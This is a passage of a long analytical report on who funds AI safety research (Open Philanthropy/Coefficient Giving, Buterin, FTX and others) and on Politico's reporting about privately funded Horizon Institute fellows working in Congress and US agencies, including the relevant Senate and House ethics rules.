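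By then people from the small institutes were working for Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser left his job as MIRI's executive director in May 2015 to become a research analyst there. Open Philanthropy's write-up of its first MIRI grant attributes its judgments mainly to Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. The Oxford institute had hired Dewey a few years earlier, and Beckstead had co-written a report there with Bostrom in 2014.

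Much of the influence ran from the AI safety field to the billionaire's staff, which makes it hard to argue that the staff invented the field and then hired people to fill it. It is also hard to see the grants as detached outside judgments, because the people choosing them and the people receiving them belonged to a small circle and had often read the same blogs.

According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to AI safety by 2023. In 2018 it gave Bostrom's institute £13.3 million, more than three times what the institute had received in its first decade. The grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute began with three researchers besides Bostrom and peaked at around 40 staff.

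Open Philanthropy also influenced which ideas about AI safety gained support. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought that making AI safe was extremely hard and that AI would at some point improve very suddenly. Campos and Schiff describe power shifting, from 2015 onward, toward Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, who expected more gradual progress and wanted to study real systems alongside the companies building them. The grants fit that description, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, sixty times its first grant to MIRI.

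That comparison overstates the bias a little, since MIRI received far more later and a laboratory costs more to run than a group of mathematicians. The less pessimistic approach might also have won without the donors' help, because machine learning was improving quickly and gave researchers something concrete to test. Still, the donors seem to have chosen among existing schools of thought more than they supplied the ideas.

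A dominant donor could not always get what it wanted. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the institute from 2020, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. The faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Its AI governance team had left in 2021 and continued as an independent nonprofit.

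### The cryptocurrency money

In 2021, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total by then. Politico drew attention to the gift in a March 2024 article, which InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, lists under the headline "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". Wikipedia gives a similar figure, $665.8 million, but for the institute's entire endowment in 2021, not just Buterin's gift.

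Buterin says the institute got about $500 million from selling the tokens. Both figures could be right. Cryptocurrency prices can change a lot within days, and selling a large holding pushes the price down, so a gift can yield much less cash than it was worth on the day it was made. The lower figure is the better one to compare with Musk's $10 million, which was ordinary money. It is still about 50% more than Open Philanthropy's total through 2023.

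The size of the gift is a poor guide to how much the institute funds each year. It made eight grants in 2025, totaling $7.08 million, according to Manifund, though it also runs its own campaigns. Buterin, who has since broken with the institute, has separately given MIRI about $5.4 million.

By the time FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research, according to Fortune (2022). That was well short of the $1 billion he had talked about giving in 2022. It is still unclear how much of the $160 million reached AI safety groups, since some recipients were waiting for their money when the exchange failed.

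Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Only part of the charity's work concerned AI. FTX's lawyers also asked the bankruptcy court for help getting records about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. FTX had also invested in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors.

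The main sums look like this:

| Donor | Main contributions | Paid or promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | $1.6 million to MIRI | Paid, mostly before 2016. He also joined the OpenAI pledge |
| Tallinn | $1.6 million to MIRI, plus most of the roughly $187 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has organized from donors other than Moskovitz | Mostly paid, with some 2026 recommendations outstanding |
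| Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and less than $45 million to OpenAI | Paid. Most of the $1 billion that he and others pledged to OpenAI never came |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Most of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had granted by 2023 and most of its much larger giving since | Committed, with some grants paid over several years |
| Buterin | About $500 million realized by the Future of Life Institute and $5.4 million to MIRI | Paid in cryptocurrency |
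| Bankman-Fried | $160 million in pledges to AI safety and other causes | Partly paid, and FTX recovered some of it |

### Did the ideas come before the money?

Work on AI safety began before any of the six donors is recorded as funding it. Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, and Bostrom was writing about existential risk by 2001. The first recorded gift from any of the six came in the winter of 2005, and the first gift above a few million dollars came in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is one of the best-known textbooks in computer science. Its third edition mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009, before Tallinn's first matching drive.

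There is also decent evidence that the ideas attracted the donors. Tallinn has cited MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence* and then gave money to the field. Several of MIRI's larger donors discovered it through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, helped interest Tegmark in the subject before he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Some of these accounts come from MIRI and its friends, who have reason to stress the institute's importance, but the dates support them.

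The claim that billionaires created AI safety is false if it means that they came up with the research questions or founded the first organizations. Tallinn is a partial exception because he co-founded two later institutes.

The claim is stronger as a claim about building a profession. Before 2015 the field consisted largely of two small institutes, both short of money and one working on the subject only part-time. Training programs, fellowships, university grants and dozens of nonprofits came later, and Campos and Schiff write that it is difficult to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's funding. For this part of the field, Tiku's guess that the ideas might have remained mostly an intellectual exercise without billionaires' money is plausible.

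The role of companies makes it hard to credit donors with more than this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei, Christiano and others wrote from inside industry, did a lot to bring the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers. ChatGPT then gave companies and governments their own reasons to care about safety. Some sort of AI safety research would surely exist today without Moskovitz, but the field would probably have fewer independent nonprofits and pay less attention to extinction.

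### How concentrated is the funding now?

Manifund's funding digest, as of November 1, 2026, has the most convenient list of current funders, with estimates of what each gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Two funders have no 2025 estimate, and the sum below counts their 2025 giving as zero.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
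| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | blank | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | blank | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
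| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 409/566, or about 72 percent, of the field's philanthropic funding. Its expected share for 2026 is 1,000/1,852, or about 54 percent. If both figures are right, the field is becoming less dependent on this one funder, even though the funder is more than doubling its giving.

The 2025 figure holds up well under other counts of Coefficient's giving. The share falls to 69 percent using Coefficient's own total of $351 million, and to 67 percent using only the $324 million from its AI fund.

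Moskovitz and Tuna may have paid for less than the 72 percent of the listed total that Coefficient directed in 2025, because other donors supplied about a fifth of the money it directed that year across all its causes. Coefficient's published figures don't show how much of that outside money went to AI. If outside donors also supplied a fifth of the AI money, the couple paid for roughly 58 percent of the listed total.

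The 2026 share is much less certain, because most of the numbers are plans. The $200 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is a target from a hiring notice that it has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing $130 million in AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Astralis had gathered $60 million by August and hoped for $100 million. If the OpenAI Foundation stops at $130 million, Astralis stops at $60 million and Longview repeats the $75 million that it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share rises to about 64 percent.

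Coefficient's share could also be far lower. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. By November its public database showed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund identified three more commitments that were missing from the database: $160 million to Resolution, a research organization; more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years; and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The grants and commitments total about $527 million. If Coefficient gave nothing else to AI in 2026 and every other funder met its target, Coefficient's share would be 38 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half."

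Besides his $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, Moskovitz promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant program that pools donors' money. If none of this money is already in Coefficient's $1 billion, it raises the share of the 2026 total connected to him and Coefficient only from 54 to 56 percent. But the overlap matters for judging independence, because a group that receives grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons appears to have three funders, when Moskovitz may be behind part of all three.

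Double counting, by contrast, inflates the total and makes Coefficient's share look smaller than it is. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years, a grant included in Coefficient's 2025 total. BlueDot now makes its own grants, which appear in the 2026 column. Removing BlueDot's row raises Coefficient's share by less than half a point, so Manifund is right that the repeats shouldn't change the overall result much.

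Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest for AI safety so far, and nearly half of what Open Philanthropy had given the whole field by 2023. Manifund says that Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, got started with $143,000 that four people gave through Manifund's own program in August 2023. Manifund makes this claim while raising money for that program, but Timaeus is a fair example of how the field now grows, with a small donor taking the first risk and Coefficient paying for expansion.

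### Companies, governments and other missing money

Manifund's table leaves out several kinds of funding, the largest of which is research that AI companies pay for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers and give them access to expensive computers, but Manifund has no figure for any of this spending.

To take an invented example, if the three companies together employed 500 people on safety at a cost of $1 million each, they would spend $500 million a year, excluding computing. Adding that to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient's share from 54 percent to about 43 percent. It is also unclear which work to count. Stopping a chatbot from insulting customers is "safety" in one sense, but companies would do it even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

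Companies also fund outside researchers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, said in October 2026 that it would provide computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued this use of its own technology at $250 million over five years. That is $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. In 2023, several leading AI companies set up a fund of more than $10 million through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the fund now appears to be winding down.

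Governments also fund AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Nobody has published how much each one contributed, so the public, corporate and philanthropic shares can't be calculated. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a program that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

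Traditional foundations provide a small share of the money. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records two grants totaling $450,000 for meetings on AI risks between leading scientists from different countries. Packard is an old foundation with no particular tie to effective altruism, so its grants are some evidence that worry about AI has spread beyond the original donors. But they come to less than a thousandth of what Coefficient says it committed to AI safety in 2025 and 2026, so they are not evidence that other funders are about to replace those donors.

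Adding the known outside sums lowers Coefficient's expected share for 2026 only to about 51 percent, even if one counts the whole Alignment Project in a single year, along with a year of Nvidia's computing and the Future of Life Institute's latest annual grants. Most of the uncertainty comes from company payrolls and the difference between funders' planned and actual spending.

An independent group can have several funders and still depend mostly on one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems robust, raised more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank launched with Open Philanthropy's money. FAR.AI says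 this diversity helps it stay independent, which may well be true, but without the amounts an outsider can't tell whether Coefficient paid a quarter of the total or nearly all of it.

Totals for the field's whole history are even less settled. Manifund's grants database, Trace, tracked $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants when it launched in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November the total had risen to $3.5 billion, partly because the compilers had found older grants and added estimates for funders who publish nothing. Manifund warns that AI software did most of the sorting by cause and may have made mistakes. The database also includes grants for animal welfare, because Coefficient and other sources publish them in the same lists. Critics have produced larger sums, such as the $5.9 billion in a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. The blog Pixel Envy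 accused the New York Post of presenting that figure deceptively.

The balance among donors may soon change again. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 3 percent of that went to AI safety, it would exceed Coefficient's entire 2026 budget for catastrophic risks. The field would then depend much less on Moskovitz and much more on people whose fortunes come from the companies its researchers are supposed to scrutinize.

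## How did privately paid fellows come to work on AI in Congress and the agencies?

AI safety donors have spent most of their money on research groups, training and think tanks. A much smaller sum paid the salaries of people working inside the US government. That spending led to the best-known article on the subject, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published on October 13, 2023.

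Bordelon wrote about fellows, who work in a government office or think tank for a year or two while an outside body pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit it had "effectively created" in 2022.

### What Politico reported

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three colleagues to prepare AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed licensing for advanced AI with the Republican Josh Hawley, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

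Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Several more were at think tanks that also received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

The critics Politico quoted objected mainly to the priorities they thought came with the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." She feared it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI its attention only once, so focusing on the wrong problems would be a serious mistake. Both also expected licensing to protect the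 largest AI companies.

Their worry about priorities could be right even if every fellow acted properly. But it assumes the fellows had some effect on what lawmakers cared about, and Politico had much better evidence about who paid the fellows than about what they did.

### From application to Senate office

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, got the idea for the fellowship while working at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Open Philanthropy grantee. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that engineers who understood AI couldn't get policy jobs, because employers found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the fellowship for a trial period.

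Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) dates the first grant, of $2,869,940, to January 2022. It supported 15 people, an average of about $191,000 each. Open Philanthropy made grants to individual fellows and to some of their host organizations, and covered the cost of running the program. So the money did not at first pass through Horizon, whose founders were working as Open Philanthropy's consultants.

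Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Five worked on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks, and the other ten on AI. The number in Congress grew with the next cohort, but readers of Politico's headline would probably not guess that most of the first fellows worked outside the government.

Horizon recruits the fellows. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. They choose one of three tracks (Congress, the executive branch or think tanks) and need no policy experience. Successful applicants train part-time for about ten weeks, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo.

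Horizon calls the next stage matching. Fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice, and each office decides whether to make an offer. According to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's original web page for the program, anyone who didn't find a host in time would have to leave. All 15 finalists in the first year found one.

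Zwetsloot was right to tell Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. It has some influence over where they go, because it picks the candidates, knows the hiring managers and discusses with each fellow which offices would suit them. But no senator has to take a Horizon fellow, and the staff who take one have usually interviewed other candidates.

Horizon pays the fellow's full salary once the placement begins. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the terms for the 2027 cohort: $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new grade for people with long experience. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted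 people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

Under Horizon's terms, the host organization directs all of the fellow's work, while Horizon offers mentoring and career advice. Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer.

Placements initially last a year, or six months for junior fellows, and can usually run for a second term. In the early program, the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all had to agree to an extension. Open Philanthropy therefore had some say over who stayed, though there is no sign that it ever used this to punish or reward anyone's views.

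### What did the fellows work on?

Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy's money paid the fellows or that they worked in the offices Politico named. Photographs from September 2023 also show at least two of them, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives.

Politico went further, writing that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills." Its evidence was the photographs and a phrase on Open Philanthropy's website about "drafting legislation." The phrase comes from a general description of congressional work, which also mentions researching policy topics, preparing for hearings and building coalitions. It is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy expected congressional fellows to do, but it doesn't show that any of them drafted an AI bill.

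Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow specialized in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking." An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law about semiconductors and research that includes some AI provisions. The committee had since hired the fellow. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions.

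Offices have an obvious reason to play down how much they depend on outside help, so these replies shouldn't count for much. Blumenthal's is the most interesting because his office declined to deny what critics feared. While the senator was designing rules for OpenAI, his staff included a former OpenAI employee whose salary came from a foundation worried about AI. That is a good reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that the fellow shaped the plan or that anyone told the fellow what to write.

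Politico did not produce an email, a draft or a former colleague's account showing that Open Philanthropy or Horizon instructed any fellow. The article documented only one attempt to promote a particular bill, by a researcher at the think tank RAND whom it did not describe as a fellow.

Critics don't need to prove that anyone gave the fellows instructions, because a donor that pays for people who already share its worries doesn't have to tell them what to do. So how Open Philanthropy and Horizon chose fellows matters more than who supervised them.

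### Did the program select for belief?

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, that said the program was open to people who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." The document also said that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests.

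The program's public announcements had been more explicit. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among the qualities the organizers wanted besides enough work experience. The 2022 post, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, changed this to alignment with Open Phil's "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks."

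In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the same forum, a reader asked how the program differed from two older fellowships. The organizers replied that they expected a fellow's experience to be much the same, but in selecting fellows they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

This is hard to reconcile with a flat denial of screening, at least for the first two cohorts. The spokespeople were talking about 2023, though, and a person can care about preventing disasters without believing that AI is likely to cause extinction. Some fellows clearly came from outside that world. But someone who thought the subject was science fiction would probably not have applied after reading the 2021 post. The organizers also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, which must have affected who heard about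 the program.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, also said that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement," even while it housed the fellowship. The forum thread lists Luke Muehlhauser, who by then oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, as the fellowship's program officer, and describes a separate project team helping to run it. Most likely, Zwetsloot's team picked the fellows using criteria the funder had approved, which would make Levine's statement accurate but rather narrow.

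The people they picked had mixed backgrounds, judging by the biographies Open Philanthropy published. Three of the first 15 had worked at organizations concerned with existential or long-term risk, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Three others had worked on the kind of problem that worried Raji. One had studied algorithmic fairness and worked on ethical AI at Salesforce. Another had worked on bias at the Census Bureau and organized for Data for Black Lives, which Politico listed among the groups trying to counter Open Philanthropy's influence.

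Neither of the two fellows in Congress had an existential-risk organization on their résumé. The one in Heinrich's office was an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia. The other, at a Senate Commerce subcommittee, had advised start-ups on selling to the government and researched AI ethics. The fellows don't look like people recruited for one cause, though the group is small and biographies are a crude guide to what people believe.

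The current call for applicants lists expertise in an area of technology as a criterion and does not mention shared priorities. If the early selection favored applicants with those priorities, at least the official criteria no longer do.

### The law that Politico cited

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 may well let nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows in the executive branch, but it appears not to let them pay fellows in Congress. Politico wrote that the act covers fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government." Lazzaro (2023) repeated the claim four days later in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated it again in 2025.

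The Act allows federal agencies to exchange staff with states, universities and certain other organizations for limited periods. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §3371*, the definition of "federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, the federal courts and a list of bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add similar bodies. The offices of senators and representatives are not on the list, and a senator's personal staff has little in common with listed bodies such as the Botanic Garden.

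The Act's definition of "other organization" includes nonprofits that advise or train governments. Horizon plausibly qualifies because it trains people for government work, and it could then be paying its Defense Department fellows under the Act. Fellows in Congress serve under House and Senate ethics rules instead. Politico's mistake matters because those rules contain a conflict-of-interest test that bears directly on the article's complaint.

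### What the House and Senate allow

Senate Rule 38 bars private money from subsidizing official Senate work. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* explains that fellowships are acceptable if they are mainly for the fellow's educational benefit and not a way of doing the Senate's core work. The supervising senator decides whether a program meets this standard.

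Horizon can make a decent case here, since it trains people who are new to policy and most of them go on to careers in it. Open Philanthropy's original page weakens that case slightly, because it said fellows would work as "fully-funded, full-time staff," which sounds more like labor than education. But Congress has accepted scientists as temporary staff on similar terms for half a century, and a strict reading would threaten nearly all of those positions.

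Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires an outsider who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If someone other than the US government pays an outsider who stays more than four weeks, the supervisor must report the source and amount of the pay when the person starts, every quarter, and when the person leaves. Highly paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. The 2025 threshold was $150,160, so Horizon's standard salary falls below it and its senior fellows' salaries would be above it.

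The conflict-of-interest test is stricter than most coverage suggested. A fellow whose pay comes mainly from one company, person or industry "may not work on issues related to the interest" of that funder. The Ethics Committee's guidance also has a broader version covering any outside entity. According to the House Ethics Manual, as quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, offices should not give a fellow work that brings "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", apart from what the fellow learns.

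Tim Stretton, who runs the work on Congress at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain.

Whether he is right depends on what counts as an "interest." If it means money, the question is whether the donors' AI shares would gain from the rules. Levine told Politico it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees acted for money. If an interest can also be a cause the funder supports, the conflict is much easier to show. Open Philanthropy says reducing risks from advanced AI is one of its top priorities, so under this reading a fellow it paid could hardly work on AI. But the same reading would stop a fellow paid by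 a cancer charity from working on cancer research, which the Senate is very unlikely to intend.

It also matters who counts as the sponsor. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. There may therefore be no relevant interest if Horizon is the sponsor, but there obviously is one if it is Open Philanthropy. Politico reported no Ethics Committee ruling on this question, and its article did not discuss the Senate's rule.

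David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a supposedly independent foundation to place foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Venkatasubramanian also called the influence "kind of hidden."

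This isn't a very convincing description of Open Philanthropy's behavior, since the organization had published the size of the first grant, the name of every fellow and the office each one joined. Skaggs was more convincing about disclosure in Congress. Nicholas Trevino and Lydia Dennett found in POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that Senate forms record the immediate sponsor but not the donors behind it. One group correctly listed itself as the source of its fellows' pay, although its program relied on sponsors such as Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A form that names only Horizon would likewise be correct but leave out Horizon's donors.

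Many fellows never filed the required forms. Trevino and Dennett compared the Senate's records with a list of fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had helped to place there between 2008 and 2018. Only 42 percent had filed at least one of the two forms, and 30 percent had filed both. People could read the forms only by visiting a Senate office. The House required no such reports, so it didn't know who was paying its fellows or how many there were.

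POGO sends fellows to Congress too, and had two on House committees when it published these findings. It posts their pay online and makes them promise not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Stretton's complaint about Horizon was therefore about safeguards, not private funding itself. POGO has urged the House to copy the Senate's disclosure rules and the Senate to enforce its own. The Senate committee's current guidance, which uses 2025 pay figures, has the same conflict test that POGO quoted years earlier, so the Senate doesn't seem to have tightened it in response to Politico's article.

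### Other people's fellows

Levine and Zwetsloot both answered Politico that other groups do the same thing. They were right, but the groups get their money from very different sources.

| Program | Who pays | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS science fellowships | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | More than 270 fellows in Congress and the agencies in 2023 |
| AAAS AI cohort of 2023 | About 35 percent from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Six fellows in Senate offices |
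| TechCongress | At first Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and now foundations such as Knight and Ford | Nearly 100 fellows in Congress between 2016 and 2023 |
| Horizon's first cohort | Open Philanthropy | 15 fellows, two of them in Congress |

Seven weeks after its article on Horizon, Politico published a story on the AAAS cohort, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Bordelon (2023) reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested an AI fellowship to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. Mundie then wrote to friends who ran technology companies asking for money. Within about two months, six AI specialists were ready to go to Senate offices, including Heinrich's and Rounds's, which already had Horizon fellows.

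AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Horizon contributed $150,000 to the cohort. Zwetsloot described the money as "leftover general funds" and said Horizon gave it because Congress urgently needed the expertise. An office could have one fellow whose salary came from a donor worried about AI and another whose salary came partly from the companies that built it. Both kinds of donor said they were helping Congress understand AI.

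Stretton said of Horizon that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress. His remark fits the AAAS cohort much better, since five companies with direct interests in AI law paid for part of that cohort. Horizon's main donor is a philanthropist who has invested in one AI company, which is a much weaker connection to the industry.

The best-documented case of a fellow working on a sponsor's issue involved nuclear energy, not AI. POGO found that a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society in 2016 worked on a major energy bill for a Senate committee. The society lobbied for a nuclear measure that became part of the bill. The fellow wrote about the work on the society's blog, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name. POGO did not accuse the society of using him to steer the bill, but thought the arrangement appeared to violate the Senate's ethics rules. Nobody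 has produced a comparable record for a Horizon fellow and an AI bill.

TechCongress shows that a fellowship can avoid some of these problems. Its founder, Travis Moore, had been a congressional aide who struggled with a cybersecurity bill a decade earlier and asked a large technology company to explain it. He told Bordelon that the experience had made him "deeply uncomfortable." TechCongress no longer accepts corporate money, and Moore considers it a red flag when applicants want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Horizon instead recruits specialists in a few technologies that its first donor considered important. Its fellows are therefore more useful to an office writing an AI bill, but the donor's priorities determined which subjects got extra staff.

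Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network with that of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, calling it "the same playbook." *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarized earlier Politico reporting that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of several people at the White House science office, including one who became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

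The methods are similar, but Schmidt's financial conflict was much clearer. He chaired a government commission on AI policy while he had investments in several AI companies, including a defense contractor that sold AI to the military. The commission recommended much more federal spending on AI.

### Horizon since 2023

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry based on tax filings, now gives a partial answer. It lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million, or 39 percent, from Good Ventures in 2023. The Good Ventures money was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

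Another $6.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money from many donors, including Open Philanthropy. If all of that came from Open Philanthropy, its share rises to 61 percent. The National Philanthropic Trust, which also distributes other people's donations, gave $7.5 million. Horizon clearly has donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, but it would have been much smaller without those two.

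The Examiner's article was the most substantial follow-up because it tried to connect fellows with a particular policy. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows. A donor trying to push one party's AI policy would probably not have chosen this mix of offices.

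Two Horizon fellows worked on export controls, the limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

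This is better evidence than Politico had, because Horizon itself says that a fellow worked in support of a policy its donors' movement favors. But someone at the bureau that enforces export controls would be expected to study them, and national security hawks in both parties wanted the controls for their own reasons. Banks's office had also joined the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The fellows may have made such work better or faster, but they are unlikely to have supplied the motive.

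According to the Examiner, some fellows have published essays against the views that critics expected them to spread, criticizing the apocalyptic case about AI and opposing heavy regulation. Horizon told the paper that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what they work on. The essays support the claim about ideological range, but they don't show how many fellows share the essayists' views.

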